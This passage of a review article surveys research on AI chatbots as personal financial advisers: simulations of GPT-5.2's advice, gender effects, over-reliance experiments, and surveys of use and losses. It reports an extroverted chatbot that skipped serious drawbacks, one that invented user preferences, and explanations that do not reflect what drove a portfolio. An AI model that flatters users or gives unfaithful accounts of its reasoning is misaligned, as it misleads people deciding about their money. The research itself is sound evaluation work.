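The researchers repeated the simulation with an "academic" prompt that few ordinary users could have written. It listed the person's age, job, income and savings, along with assumptions about investment returns, taxes and state pensions. In it, the researchers also told GPT-5.2 to act as an adviser with academic training in life-cycle planning and to serve the client's best interest.

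This prompt improved the advice in several ways, but it did not improve rebalancing. Round numbers became less common, people spent more of their savings in retirement, and spending fell less after a job loss and recovered faster. The implied $\beta$ dropped to 0.990.

The improvement must have come partly from the wording of the academic prompt, not just from the extra facts in it. When the researchers added the missing financial details to the respondents' own prompts and asked for amounts directly, 18.7% of saving rates were still multiples of 10%, and spending after a job loss fell almost as much as before. The academic prompt named the theory that the researchers used to judge the answers and stated that the client did not care about wealth after death, which their theoretical model also assumes. Some of the improvement may therefore only mean that GPT-5.2 followed a strong hint about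 the expected answer.

Ordinary differences between users had smaller effects. In the simulations, prompts from people who had missed at least one of five questions on a financial literacy test led to 4.1% less wealth at age 60 than prompts from people who had answered all five correctly, mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended fewer shares. Prompts from people who had not recently used AI for financial advice led to 5.7% less wealth than prompts from people who had, almost entirely because of lower saving. Most benchmarks give every model the same expert-written question, so they cannot detect these differences.

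### Differences by gender and race

Prompts written by women led to 4.1% less wealth at age 60 than prompts written by men, again mainly because of a lower proportion of shares. The difference could arise because women ask different questions or because the model treats women differently. To separate these causes, Choukhmane and colleagues took the 83% of prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. They then estimated

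$$Y = \beta_D \times \text{female author} + \beta_S \times \text{female label} + \text{controls} + \varepsilon,$$

where $Y$ is the recommended change in the proportion of wealth held in broad share funds that year. $\beta_D$ is the effect of what women write, and $\beta_S$ the effect of the label on otherwise identical prompts. They did the same for race.

| Comparison | Effect of the author's prompt | Effect of the label | Total |
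|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | −0.96 points | −0.54 points | −1.50 points |
| Black and White people | +0.66 points | +0.03 points | +0.69 points |
| Asian and White people | −0.65 points | −0.16 points | −0.81 points |

About two thirds of the gender gap came from what people wrote. Men mentioned shares and investment strategies more often, while women wrote more about debt and safe deposits. If those words reflect what people want, different advice may be appropriate. The other third is harder to defend, because GPT-5.2 gave different advice on the same prompt after one short sentence about gender. The model might be using gender to guess how much risk someone will accept, or repeating a stereotype, but asking the person would be better in either case.

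The race labels had no detectable effect, but the simulation's estimates for saving are too imprecise to contradict the Georgia study, in which race changed the recommended emergency savings. A Black label could have changed the recommended saving rate by anywhere from about −5.5 to +5.8 percentage points. The researchers also note that developers may train models specifically to ignore statements such as "I am Black", while a name or dialect could still influence the advice.

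### Heuristic collapse

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested whether models take account of a client's whole situation, as good advice must. They created 1,000 artificial clients with different ages, incomes, savings, debts, family circumstances, investment periods and attitudes to risk. Four OpenAI models each built a portfolio for every client from the same 20 products. Ross and Lo then fitted a simpler statistical model that predicts the recommended portfolio from the client's details, and measured how much each detail contributed.

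They use the term heuristic collapse for a decision that should depend on many details but in practice depends on one or two. If detail $j$ accounts for a share $s_j$ of the predictive weight, the concentration is

$$\text{FC} = \sum_j s_j^2.$$

The concentration is 0.10 if ten details are equally important and 1 if only one matters. It was 0.78 for the amount that GPT-4o put into shares, because the client's stated attitude to risk had 88% of the weight. The table shows this weight for all four models, with and without web search.

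| Model | Weight of stated risk tolerance, no search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 51% |

A client who calls himself aggressive but will need the money in two years could get nearly the same proportion of shares as one who can wait thirty. Financial suitability rules require an adviser to consider both how much risk a client wants and how much the client can afford. Reading a single answer would not reveal the problem, because the explanation might mention the client's age, debts and children even if none of them affected the portfolio.

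The models' heavy reliance on risk tolerance may be partly justified. In the simplest textbook theory, the best proportion of shares depends on a person's attitude to risk and on market returns, not on age or wealth. Earlier researchers found the same pattern and considered it broadly appropriate. Life-cycle theory gives age a role but doesn't require every detail to have equal weight. Ross and Lo also varied the details independently, so their clients include combinations that are rare in real life. The newer models relied less on risk tolerance than GPT-4o did.

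GPT-5.2 did adjust for age in the simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues, where the proportion of shares it recommended fell after age 45. This may be because only 40% of the respondents' investment questions mentioned attitudes to risk, so the model often had to use other information. Advice may therefore be less personal for users who call themselves "aggressive" than for those who describe their circumstances.

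Web search did not help every model, and it made the three GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike across clients. The models also used web search for almost no clients unless the instructions required it, even when the prompt encouraged it.

### How both headline results can be right

Stanford's business school quotes Tim de Silva as saying that AI advice is "better than the way many people make decisions", which could be true even with a failure rate of 57%.

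| | Saturn | Choukhmane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Set questions on pensions, tax, debt and similar subjects | People's own requests for advice on spending and investing |
| Marking | Every required figure, rule, warning and deadline | The savings and investments that result from following the advice |
| Comparison | A complete answer | What the respondents do now, and economic theory |

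A reply could do well in the simulation but fail under all-pass marking. GPT-5.2 told the 26-year-old to put long-term savings into broad funds, using American retirement accounts first, but didn't mention the yearly contribution limits on those accounts. If a rubric required replies to mention the limits, this one would fail, but a person who had kept everything in cash would still probably be better off following it.

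The simulation also cannot capture the errors that cost the most in Saturn's test. It converts each reply into amounts for spending and four kinds of investment, then applies the tax rules correctly. If a model invented a tax exemption, the simulated person would not be charged for relying on it. The simulated gains from AI advice therefore exclude losses such as the £17,500 pension charge.

Saturn's test doesn't show what people would have done without a chatbot. Some would have found the right answer on a government website, while others would have asked a relative or done nothing. Researchers could find out whether a 43% pass rate is an improvement by giving the same 121 questions to members of the public with an ordinary search engine and marking their answers by the same rule.

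## Experiments on how people use AI financial answers

The simulated savers in the study by Choukhmane and colleagues followed every recommendation to the dollar. Real people follow some answers fully, follow others partly and ignore the rest. Experimenters can measure how closely people follow advice if they decide in advance what the advice will be. They can give sound advice to one group and bad advice to a similar group, then compare the groups' decisions to see how much difference the bad advice made.

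### How researchers measure reliance

When the advice is a number, a common measure is the weight of advice. A participant makes a first estimate, sees the advice and then gives a final estimate:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}.$$

Suppose someone expects a share to cost $100 in a month, a chatbot forecasts $200, and the person changes their estimate to $170. The weight they gave the advice is (170 − 100)/(200 − 100) = 0.7, meaning they moved 70% of the way towards it. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it. It does not show whether moving was wise, because it is 0.7 whether the share ends the month at $190 or at $105.

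For answers that are simply right or wrong, researchers can count how often people follow the wrong ones:

$$\text{over-reliance rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers followed}}{\text{wrong answers shown}}.$$

The under-reliance rate is the share of right answers that people reject. If someone sees ten right and ten wrong answers and follows nine of the right ones and six of the wrong ones, their over-reliance rate is 60% and their under-reliance rate is 10%.

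If people check a model less as it becomes more accurate, their bad decisions don't fall in proportion to its errors. Suppose an older version of the same invented chatbot was wrong 20% of the time and users followed half of its wrong answers, so 10% of their decisions were bad. The new version is wrong only 5% of the time, but users follow 90% of its wrong answers, so 4.5% of their decisions are bad. If they had stayed as careful as before, only 2.5% would be. A smaller improvement in accuracy could leave users with more bad decisions than before. If the new version were wrong 12% of the time and users still followed 90% of its wrong answers, 10.8% of their decisions would be bad.

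There is some evidence that people do adjust in this way. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, cite an earlier study in which recruiters screened CVs less well because they trusted a high-performing AI too much. In a rock–paper–scissors experiment described in *Dynamics of reliance on algorithmic advice*, players often underused an algorithm's recommendations, particularly after early errors, but relied on it more after early successes.

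Many studies measure trust instead of reliance, usually with a rating scale. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) treats trust as a state of mind and over-reliance as behaviour that results from too much trust. But people may also follow an answer to save time, so they can over-rely on it without trusting it too much.

### Good and bad investment advice in Ontario

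The Ontario Securities Commission, a Canadian financial regulator, wanted to know whether people follow investment advice more closely from a person or from AI, and whether they notice bad advice. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024) describes an experiment in which 7,771 Canadian adults divided an imaginary $20,000 among shares, fixed-income investments such as bonds, and cash.

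Participants first answered three questions about their age, their attitude to risk and when they might need the money. Their answers determined whether they were classed as growth, balanced or conservative investors. Most then received a suggested split from an invented firm. The adviser was a person called Alex, Alex with an AI tool, or an AI tool called Kai. Some suggestions followed widely accepted principles, while others clearly broke them, for example by putting 75% of a conservative investor's money into shares.

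The first attempt did not work as intended because participants wanted about 20% in cash regardless of the advice. The unsound suggestions also put 20% in cash, far above industry norms, so participants stuck to them more closely than to the sound ones. Three months later, the researchers tested new unsound suggestions with only 5% in cash and added a group that received no advice.

Participants gave no first estimate, but the choices of similar people in the unadvised group can substitute for one, which allows a rough calculation of the weight of advice. The table gives the percentage in shares.

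| Investor type | Chosen without advice | Sound advice | Chosen after sound advice | Unsound advice | Chosen after unsound advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 57% | 80% | 63% | 15% | 50% |
| Balanced | 41% | 60% | 47% | 20% | 35% |
| Conservative | 35% | 20% | 28% | 75% | 45% |

After unsound advice to put 75% into shares, investors whom the questionnaire had just classed as conservative put in 45% instead of 35%. On $20,000, that is $2,000 more in shares. They moved 25% of the way towards the unsound advice, compared with 47% for sound advice. Balanced investors moved 29% of the way towards unsound advice and 32% towards sound advice, while growth investors moved 17% and 26%. People seem to have discounted the bad advice somewhat without rejecting it. The comparison is approximate, partly because the results for sound advice come from the first round.

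In the published result, participants deviated 74% less from sound suggestions than from unsound ones. This doesn't by itself show that they could tell the two apart, because much of that gap would exist even if nobody had read the advice. The sound suggestions were closer to what people wanted anyway. The researchers measured deviation by squaring the difference for each type of investment and adding the squares. On that measure, the average choice of balanced investors who got no advice was already about 70% closer to the sound suggestion than to the unsound one.

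Who gave the advice made little difference. Participants who heard from Alex with an AI tool deviated 8.9% less than those who heard from Alex alone, but this result (p = 0.037) was not significant at the 0.0125 threshold the researchers had set to account for multiple comparisons. Kai and Alex had similar influence, and the researchers found no sign that bad advice was more persuasive from either one. The experiment is therefore evidence that people partly follow bad investment advice, but not that they do so because it comes from AI.

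People rated unsound advice as slightly less trustworthy than sound human advice when AI was involved, though the largest difference was only 2.8%. They did not lower their trust ratings in the same way for unsound advice from Alex alone. Yet they deviated from unsound suggestions to a similar degree regardless of the source.

### Explanations that hid errors

In *Credit where credit is due*, a study for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested whether people are less likely to follow bad advice when they are shown how a system reached it. They asked 8,860 British adults to imagine being five different people who had applied for credit. An algorithm had helped to decide each application, and participants knew that it could make mistakes. They had to accept or challenge each decision, and earned money for every correct judgement.

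Two of the decisions were right and three were deliberately wrong. In one wrong decision, the algorithm used a debt collection record that was not in the applicant's profile. In another, it rejected someone with an income of £180,000 based only on past debt collections. In the third, it did not use an income of £280,000.

Each participant saw one of four explanations. The data-centric one listed all the information available to the algorithm, with its source and the average for past applicants. The features-based one showed only the facts the algorithm had used, how important each was, and whether it helped or hurt the application. A combined version had elements of both, and the fullest added the exact decision rule. The table shows how many people accepted each wrong decision, calculated from the published percentages, and how many felt confident they could challenge one.

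| Explanation | False debt record | One fact only | Income ignored | Average over-reliance | Felt confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centric | 8% | 23% | 49% | 27% | 72% |
| Features-based | 6% | 29% | 60% | 32% | 78% |
| Combined | 6% | 29% | 64% | 33% | 76% |
| Combined with rule | 8% | 41% | 69% | 39% | 76% |

The fullest explanation raised over-reliance from 27% to 39% and made people more confident. It did not make them more accepting in general, since participants in every group wrongly challenged only about 5% of the correct decisions. Participants also understood the explanation, since the proportion who could name the most important fact in the algorithm's decision rose from 67% with the data-centric explanation to about 85%.

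Belton and colleagues offer two possible reasons. More text may make an error harder to spot, or people who see a rule may check whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether the rule is sensible. The second explanation fits the results better, because adding the rule did the most harm when the rule itself was faulty. It made little difference with the false debt record, where people only had to compare two entries.

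The algorithm was a simple decision tree, not a language model. A decision counted as wrong if it disagreed with the researchers' own prediction of missed payments, so someone could be marked wrong for reasonably refusing credit because of a recent debt collection. But a chatbot's explanation may be an even worse guide, because it may not describe what led to the answer. When Ross and Lo required GPT-5.4 to search the web, model judges preferred the depth of its new explanations for 83% of clients, although its portfolios had become less personal.

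### Tone and financial knowledge

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025), participants talked with a chatbot rather than reading fixed texts, as participants did in the Ontario and FCA experiments. The researchers recruited 64 people through a university and kept the data from 60. Each participant played an invented investor, such as a cautious one who wanted regular dividends. The chatbot, built on Meta's small Llama-3.1 8B model, first asked about the investor's preferences. The participant then discussed four companies with it and ranked them as investments.

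A financial expert had already ranked the companies by how well they suited each investor. Spearman's correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. With four companies and no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{10},$$

where $d$ is the difference between a company's two ranks. Swapping the top two companies gives 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

Every participant used two versions of the chatbot. Half compared a version that had information about the investor's preferences with one that did not. The other half compared two versions that both had this information but differed in personality. One was extroverted and agreeable, and the other was conscientious and more reserved.

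| Chatbot | Agreement with the expert | Willingness to use it, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Without preferences | 0.11 | 5.3 |
| With preferences | 0.31 | 5.5 |
| Extroverted | 0.12 | 5.5 |
| Conscientious | 0.26 | 4.9 |

Participants preferred the extroverted chatbot but made better choices with the conscientious one. The extroverted chatbot used more positive words and tended not to mention serious drawbacks, while the conscientious one talked more about risks and uncertainty. The preference is fairly well supported (p = 0.005). The difference in decisions is less certain, because only 31 people took part in this comparison and Takayanagi and colleagues do not report that the difference was statistically significant. Participants at least did not choose better with the chatbot they preferred.

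The first comparison also suggests that people can find a conversation about the wrong share about as pleasant as one about the right share. Taking the investor's preferences into account seems to have improved people's rankings, but they rated the two versions about equally on everything except the information provided.

Earlier in the conversation, some participants with poor financial knowledge confused growth shares with value shares, so they gave the chatbot wrong or contradictory answers about what the investor wanted. The chatbot also invented preferences. For the risk-taking investor, it recorded 53% of preferences correctly, compared with 89% for a human expert and 50% for guessing.

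When the chatbot had misunderstood most of the preferences, participants' rankings of the shares correlated at −0.23 with the expert's. Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot steered people towards unsuitable shares. They may well be right, but the published averages imply that this group had only about seven people. Participants who gave confused answers might also have ranked the shares badly without the chatbot.

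In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, published in September 2026, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha varied an adviser's tone and label separately. They asked 285 American adults to rate advice on personal money decisions. The recommendation and figures stayed the same, but the advice was written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or members of an online forum. Some participants saw a label that matched the style, some saw a wrong label and some saw none.

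The style of the text affected people's ratings more broadly than the label did. Labeling the text as a planner's mainly made the source seem more knowledgeable. When participants ranked all three styles, they put the planner's first even without labels. Chatbots can easily write like a planner, so the style is no guarantee that anyone qualified has reviewed the advice.

The experiment measured intended reliance, meaning how comfortable people would feel following the advice. Ratings of the message, its risks and its source, together with overall quality and trust, explained 82.9% of the variation in intended reliance. Style, label and type of decision alone explained at most 14.8% of the variation in any of the final judgements. The 82.9% is probably inflated, because each person gave all the ratings for a text within minutes and likely marked a text they liked highly on everything. Nobody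 had to act on the advice, and the researchers had checked it for accuracy, so the experiment could not measure how often people over-rely on advice.

There is little direct evidence on financial literacy. Participants in Kapadia and colleagues' study averaged 2.66 out of 3 on a short literacy test, so there were few low scorers to compare. Knowledge of AI may also matter. Researchers asked 3,600 Americans to imagine getting stock market advice. They report in Quartz's *When it comes to investing and planning your financial future* that trust in AI advisers depended on who people were and what they already knew about AI. This finding does not show who would have noticed a mistake.

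### Executives, consultants and one Nvidia forecast

Professional experience does not always protect people. For *Research*, an article in *Harvard Business Review*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chip maker Nvidia. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes the procedure. Participants looked at a recent price chart and privately forecast the price a month ahead. Some then discussed the share in small groups without AI, while the rest consulted ChatGPT and could not talk to colleagues. Everyone then made a second forecast.

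People who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11, while those who talked to one another lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts had proved less accurate than their original ones, while the discussion groups' revised forecasts had proved more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a price with decimals, which the researchers treat as a sign of overconfidence.

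Participants were randomly assigned to use ChatGPT or discuss their forecasts, so the $7.31 gap between the two groups' changes is good evidence that the source of advice affected the forecasts. It does not show how much ChatGPT contributed, because no group reconsidered their forecasts alone. The evidence on accuracy is weaker. People raised their forecasts after using ChatGPT and lowered them after discussion, so the ChatGPT users would have been more accurate if Nvidia's price had risen enough. The researchers also did not plant an error in the advice, and a forecast that turns out too high may have been reasonable when someone made it.

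Still, separate evidence suggests that ChatGPT's optimism was a fault. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models are too inclined to expect recent trends to continue, although the returns of individual shares tend to reverse. The models' forecasts were too optimistic, and the ranges they gave were too narrow. If an executive looked at Nvidia's rising chart and expected the rise to continue, ChatGPT may therefore have repeated the same mistake in more detail. The version of ChatGPT in the experiment also had no live market data.

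An experiment by the consulting firm BCG found both large benefits and large harms from using GPT-4. About 90% of participants improved at inventing new products when they used it, and they performed 40% better than people working without it. On a business problem beyond the model's abilities, people who used GPT-4 did 23% worse than those who did not. Neither task was a household money decision. Together with the Nvidia result, this suggests that people with business experience do not reliably know when to set an AI answer aside.

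### When people reject good advice

Experiments that measure only over-reliance can make any use of AI seem risky. Bahr, in *FCA*, describes a trial in which nearly 3,500 people representative of the British population made decisions about repaying debts. A simple automated advice tool significantly improved those decisions, so people who ignored such a tool would have lost money. Many participants said they would pay more for the tool than it saved them, perhaps because managing several debts is tiring.

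Yang and colleagues found that people sometimes ignore useful advice. They worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks and approached customers visiting a branch. Customers received money to invest in personal loans, made a first choice, and then received advice. Some got it from an AI, and others from a banker who saw the AI's suggestion and then decided what to advise. Another group got the banker's advice without learning that an AI was involved.

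Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker was involved, especially for riskier loans, and this left them better off. The bankers had changed some of the AI's suggestions, but this did not make the advice better or worse on average. On the whole, customers who dealt with the AI alone made too little use of advice that could have earned them more. The bankers' changes might explain part of the difference between the two groups.

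Whether customers knew that the banker had used AI made no significant difference. This suggests they were not reasoning that a person and a machine together would catch more errors. A follow-up online experiment pointed to emotional reassurance instead. Reassurance would work just as well for bad advice, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a banker's involvement can raise reliance "for better or worse".

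Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) seem to have found the opposite in *Trust and reliance on AI*. They ran an experiment with real payments in which advice came with or without the information that an AI had produced it. They report that merely knowing the advice came from an AI led people to follow it too much, even against the available evidence and their own assessment. This often cost them money and harmed other people too. *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (2026), a student thesis that used a simplified version of the task, calls the task a trust game, in which one player typically hands money to another and hopes to get some of it back.

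The two results can both be right. The German customers were in their own bank, where a banker's support was a familiar alternative to the AI, while players in an abstract game had little other information to use. Reliance on AI clearly depends on who the alternative adviser is. Dolan (2026) reports in *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner* that people accept financial advice far more readily from a partner than from an AI, mainly because they feel that a partner cares about them. Giving the AI a human-like name narrowed the difference. Since a name does not improve the advice, using one would reduce under-reliance on a good system but increase over-reliance on a bad one.

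*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026) describes Wharton School research in which people tended to adopt AI answers without much thought. They became more accurate when the AI was right and significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Getting people to accept fewer AI answers across the board would therefore prevent some errors and cause others.

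### What might reduce over-reliance

The most useful remedies for over-reliance would lead people to reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. Researchers and designers have proposed several remedies, but few have been properly tested on financial decisions.

| Remedy | Evidence from money decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Decide before seeing the AI's answer | Everyone did so in the Nvidia and savings-bank experiments | No comparison group |
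| Make the answer easy to check | FCA credit decisions | People caught far more of the errors they could check |
| State the uncertainty | Takayanagi and colleagues' two personalities | Possibly better choices, but people liked the chatbot less |
| Explain in more detail | FCA credit decisions | More over-reliance |
| Talk to other people | Nvidia forecasts | Better forecasts, but without any AI advice |

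Deciding before seeing the AI's answer should help because people can then compare that answer with their own view. The executives wrote down a forecast before they opened ChatGPT, but their revised forecasts were still worse on average. Writing down a forecast first may have limited ChatGPT's influence, but it did not fully protect them. To test the method, researchers would have to make some people decide first and show others the AI's answer immediately.

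The case for making answers easy to check is stronger. Among FCA participants given the data-centric explanation, 92% challenged the decision with the false debt record, which they could easily spot by comparing the profile with the algorithm's data. Only 77% and 51% challenged the two decisions with faulty logic. Participants also rejected few correct decisions. The decisions differed in other ways, so this is not a controlled test of checking. A chatbot could similarly place a savings limit next to the sentence from the government page that states it. This kind of checking would not help with a portfolio that ignores a client's age, because no single line of the answer is false.

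The models that Okumura tested usually dropped their caution about cause and effect when they gave practical advice. When asked to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships", they restored it in 71% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Such a follow-up question is easy to ask, but a person has to know to ask it. Okumura tested only models, so the experiment does not show whether people act differently when they read the warnings.

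People who used Takayanagi and colleagues' conscientious chatbot seem to have made better choices, but they were less willing to use it again. A company that judges its chatbot by customer ratings or repeat visits could therefore choose the cheerful version, and may hesitate to include more warnings.

Discussion with other people remains promising. After their Nvidia experiment, Parra-Moyano and colleagues recommend using AI for a first assessment and then debating it as a group, but no group in the experiment did both. The combination needs its own test because colleagues who have all consulted the same chatbot might simply agree with one another.

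### From an experiment to a person's savings

Most participants had little to lose. The Ontario investors divided hypothetical money, Takayanagi and colleagues' participants chose for fictional clients, and Kapadia and colleagues' participants only gave ratings. The FCA paid participants for correct judgements, which rewards attention but doesn't reproduce the worry of being refused credit. The savings-bank experiment came closest to an ordinary decision because real customers invested real money, although they had just been given it. People might check advice more carefully before risking their own savings, but they might also rely more on an adviser when they are worried, as the bank's customers did with riskier loans.

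People on online panels may differ from the people most at risk. Kapadia and colleagues accepted only people who had completed at least 100 earlier tasks with an approval rate of 95% or more, and three quarters of their participants used AI regularly or frequently. People with that much task experience are used to reading instructions closely. Many studies also include questions to catch inattentive participants, which remind them to concentrate in a way that a tired borrower using a phone is not reminded.

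The FCA experiment also had an unusually high number of errors. Three of the five credit decisions were wrong, and participants had received a warning. Anyone who notices one error will look harder for the next. But someone whose chatbot has been right about their bills and bank charges for months may have stopped checking by the time it makes its first serious mistake, and a one-hour session cannot show this.

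The systems in these experiments are mostly old or simple by the standards of late 2026. They include a decision tree, a small Llama model from 2024, a version of ChatGPT without live prices, and fixed suggestions that the researchers wrote themselves. Age matters less for the fixed suggestions, because they are used to measure how people respond to a particular piece of bad advice, not how often a model gives it. But current chatbots also ask questions, remember earlier conversations and defend an answer when someone doubts it. People who disagreed with Kai's suggestion of 75% in shares met no such resistance and only had to type a different number.

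## Surveys, field data and reported losses

Around half of adults in Britain and the United States report using AI for financial guidance, according to Choukhmane and colleagues, who cite surveys by Lloyds Banking Group and J.D. Power. Such surveys cover what people do with their own money, which few experiments can study. But the results depend heavily on what counts as guidance and whom the pollsters asked.

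### How many people ask AI about money

Lloyds, a large British bank, surveyed adults online, by phone and in person, according to Finextra's *28m Brits use AI tools to help manage their money*. In the past year, 56% had used AI "to help with budgeting, saving, or seeking information about money" (TechRepublic, *Brits Bank on AI*, 2025). This would include asking what a direct debit is. Credit Connect's *Over 28m use AI to manage their money* (2025) reports that 37% of these users wanted investment research or recommendations and 26% wanted help with debt, which would be about 21% and 15% of all adults.

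Abdi (2026), in *Millions turn to AI for financial advice despite FCA warnings*, uses a narrower definition than Lloyds and puts the number of people in the UK who use AI for financial planning advice at more than three million, compared with Lloyds' 28.8 million. Lloyds also had a product to promote, a money assistant whose launch Jones (2025) reported in *Lloyds Banking Group launches AI-powered financial assistant* three days after news of the survey appeared.

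The American figure comes from J.D. Power, a market research company, which asked 4,000 consumers in July 2025 whether they had "used an AI tool to get financial advice or information" in the past three months, and 51% said yes. Yet J.D. Power's *How Consumers Are Leveraging AI in Financial Services* (2025) also reports that 49% of consumers did not use AI tools to find information at all. Among people under 40, the share who had supposedly received financial advice or information from AI (62%) was higher than the share who used AI (61%).

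The most likely explanation is that J.D. Power put the advice question only to people who already used AI. In that case, the share of all consumers is about 0.51 × 0.51, or 26%. In a Harris Poll for the comparison site NerdWallet, a similar share of American adults (496 of 2,084, or 24%) had asked a chatbot about personal finance. A quarter is therefore a better estimate than a half for American adults in 2025. J.D. Power's 2026 figure of 53%, reported in Crowdfund Insider's *AI Financial Advice Sought By Financially Stressed*, may have the same problem.

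Other surveys sampled different groups. Gallup and Edward Jones, a financial advisory firm, surveyed Americans who had sought financial advice in the past year. About one in five had turned to AI and about a third to a professional adviser, according to Fortune (2026). The consulting firm EY reported in April 2026 that 49% of its respondents had used AI in the previous six months to help with saving or investing, as Randall notes. The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* covers 666 people in the UK aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were considering them. Four in five of the less experienced had used AI for help with investing.

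| Sponsor | People surveyed | Use that counted | Share | Sponsor's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyds | UK adults | Budgeting, saving or information about money, past year | 56% | Offers its own AI assistant |
| J.D. Power | 4,000 US consumers | Financial advice or information, past three months | 51%, probably of AI users | Writes for banks |
| NerdWallet | 2,084 US adults | Personal finance questions to a chatbot | 24% | Competes for the same readers |
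| Edward Jones | US adults who had sought financial advice | Advice from AI, past year | About 20% | Sells human advice |
| FCA | UK investors and likely investors, 18–40 | Help with investing | About 80% of the less experienced | Regulates advice |

In TD Bank's yearly survey of 2,500 Americans, the share who had asked a language model for financial advice rose from 10% to 55% in one year, according to American Banker's *More Americans asking AI for financial advice*. Use has certainly grown, but a change in the question or the sample could explain part of such a large increase.

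### Trusting, checking and acting

In a survey by BestMoney, another comparison site, 76% said they had acted on AI guidance (NYSSCPA, *Many Consumers Turn to Generative AI for Guidance*). Only 58% reported using AI for financial information, so the 76% is presumably a share of those users, which would be about 44% of everyone surveyed. Acting on guidance could mean anything from cancelling a streaming subscription to moving a pension.

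Levels of trust vary even more. BestMoney found that 82% trusted AI for financial information, while Financial Health Network's *The Early Adopters* found that only 12% trusted chatbots for financial advice. People may reasonably trust a chatbot to explain compound interest but not to choose their investments. Trust in a source is also a poor predictor of whether people use it. About eight in ten Americans in Gallup's survey had at least some confidence in human advisers, but most of those who sought advice did not go to one.

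In J.D. Power's survey, only 13% of respondents said they trusted AI information completely and did not need to verify it (18% of those under 40). In the FCA survey, 86% of the young investors understood that they should check the sources, yet 38% thought it fine to make an investment decision based solely on AI output. Those shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% gave both answers. Some people evidently know they should check but don't plan to, so what people say about their checking is weak evidence of what they do.

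### The 19% who said they lost money

The most widely repeated figure for harm comes from Pearl, which sells AI answers backed by a network of 12,000 human experts. The polling company Censuswide surveyed 2,000 Americans for Pearl in 2025, according to FA Magazine's *AI Chatbots Aren't Immune To Giving Bad Money Advice, Studies Find* (2025). Among all respondents, 19% said they had lost more than $100 because of bad AI advice, and among Generation Z the share was 27%.

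Pearl did not define "bad advice" or ask how people had lost the money, according to the Ohio Society of CPAs' *Poll* (2025). The losses could include a tax penalty, a useless purchase, or a cryptocurrency that fell in price after the respondent bought it, even if the advice was reasonable at the time. The advice may not have been about finance. Live Science attributes the losses to following financial advice, but in FA Magazine's account, both the result and the comment by Pearl's chief executive refer only to "bad AI advice". The survey also covered technical support and home improvement, where a botched repair can easily cost $100.

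It is also unclear which respondents and what period each percentage covers. In the survey, 20% of respondents said they had acted on AI financial advice, and 19% reported losing money. If both figures refer to all 2,000 people and the same period, 400 people acted and 380 of them lost money, which is hard to believe. The 20% may cover only the previous 30 days, while the losses could date from any time. But 22% said they followed AI advice on buying shares, and that figure should not be higher than the one for all financial advice.

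Pearl's respondents may also have used AI more than the general public does. In the previous 30 days, 61% of them had followed AI advice in at least one professional field. A Pew Research Center survey cited by Live Science found that, as of 2025, 34% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. Use of other chatbots accounts for some of the difference, but probably not all.

In NerdWallet's survey, 29% of the 496 people who had asked a chatbot about personal finance said it had hurt their financial situation, and 39% said it had helped. The 29% is about 144 people, or 7% of the whole sample. That is well below Pearl's 19%, even though "hurt" could include losses under $100. The same person can be both helped and hurt. In a survey reported by Fortune (2025), 80% of millennials and Generation Z who had used AI for financial advice said it had helped, and over half had made a bad decision.

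Pearl's result also lacks a comparison with other sources of advice. CFP Board (2025), which certifies human financial planners, reports that 39% of Americans had lost $250 or more to bad online advice. That is twice Pearl's share, at a higher threshold, but it does not show that AI is safer, because more people read about money online than ask a chatbot. A fair comparison would count the users of each source, cover the same period, measure gains as well as losses, and estimate what people would have done without the advice. In the simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues, following GPT-5.2's advice improved most people's saving, which a survey of losses alone would miss.

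Self-reports can also miss harm. Live Science gives the example of Suzy, whose chatbot overlooks her younger spouse's poor health in its pension calculation and suggests a conversion that raises her health insurance premiums two years later. She may never connect the higher premiums with the chatbot's advice. The true rate of loss could therefore be higher or lower than 19%, and Pearl's survey gives little evidence either way.

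### Trading while ChatGPT is down

A study of investors' questions to an AI platform, described by CUHK Business School, found heavier trading in shares that attracted many questions. But news can prompt both the questions and the trades. Professor Wu, one of the researchers, warns that the link does not show that AI causes market movements.

Outages help separate the two explanations. When ChatGPT fails unexpectedly, investors lose access to it for reasons that normally have nothing to do with the companies whose shares they trade. Researchers can then compare trading during the failure with trading in the same shares at similar times. They can also compare shares that differ in how much an investor would need ChatGPT. If $V$ is average trading volume on a logarithmic scale, the extra effect on companies with fresh news is

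$$\left(V^{\text{outage}}_{\text{news}} - V^{\text{normal}}_{\text{news}}\right) - \left(V^{\text{outage}}_{\text{quiet}} - V^{\text{normal}}_{\text{quiet}}\right).$$

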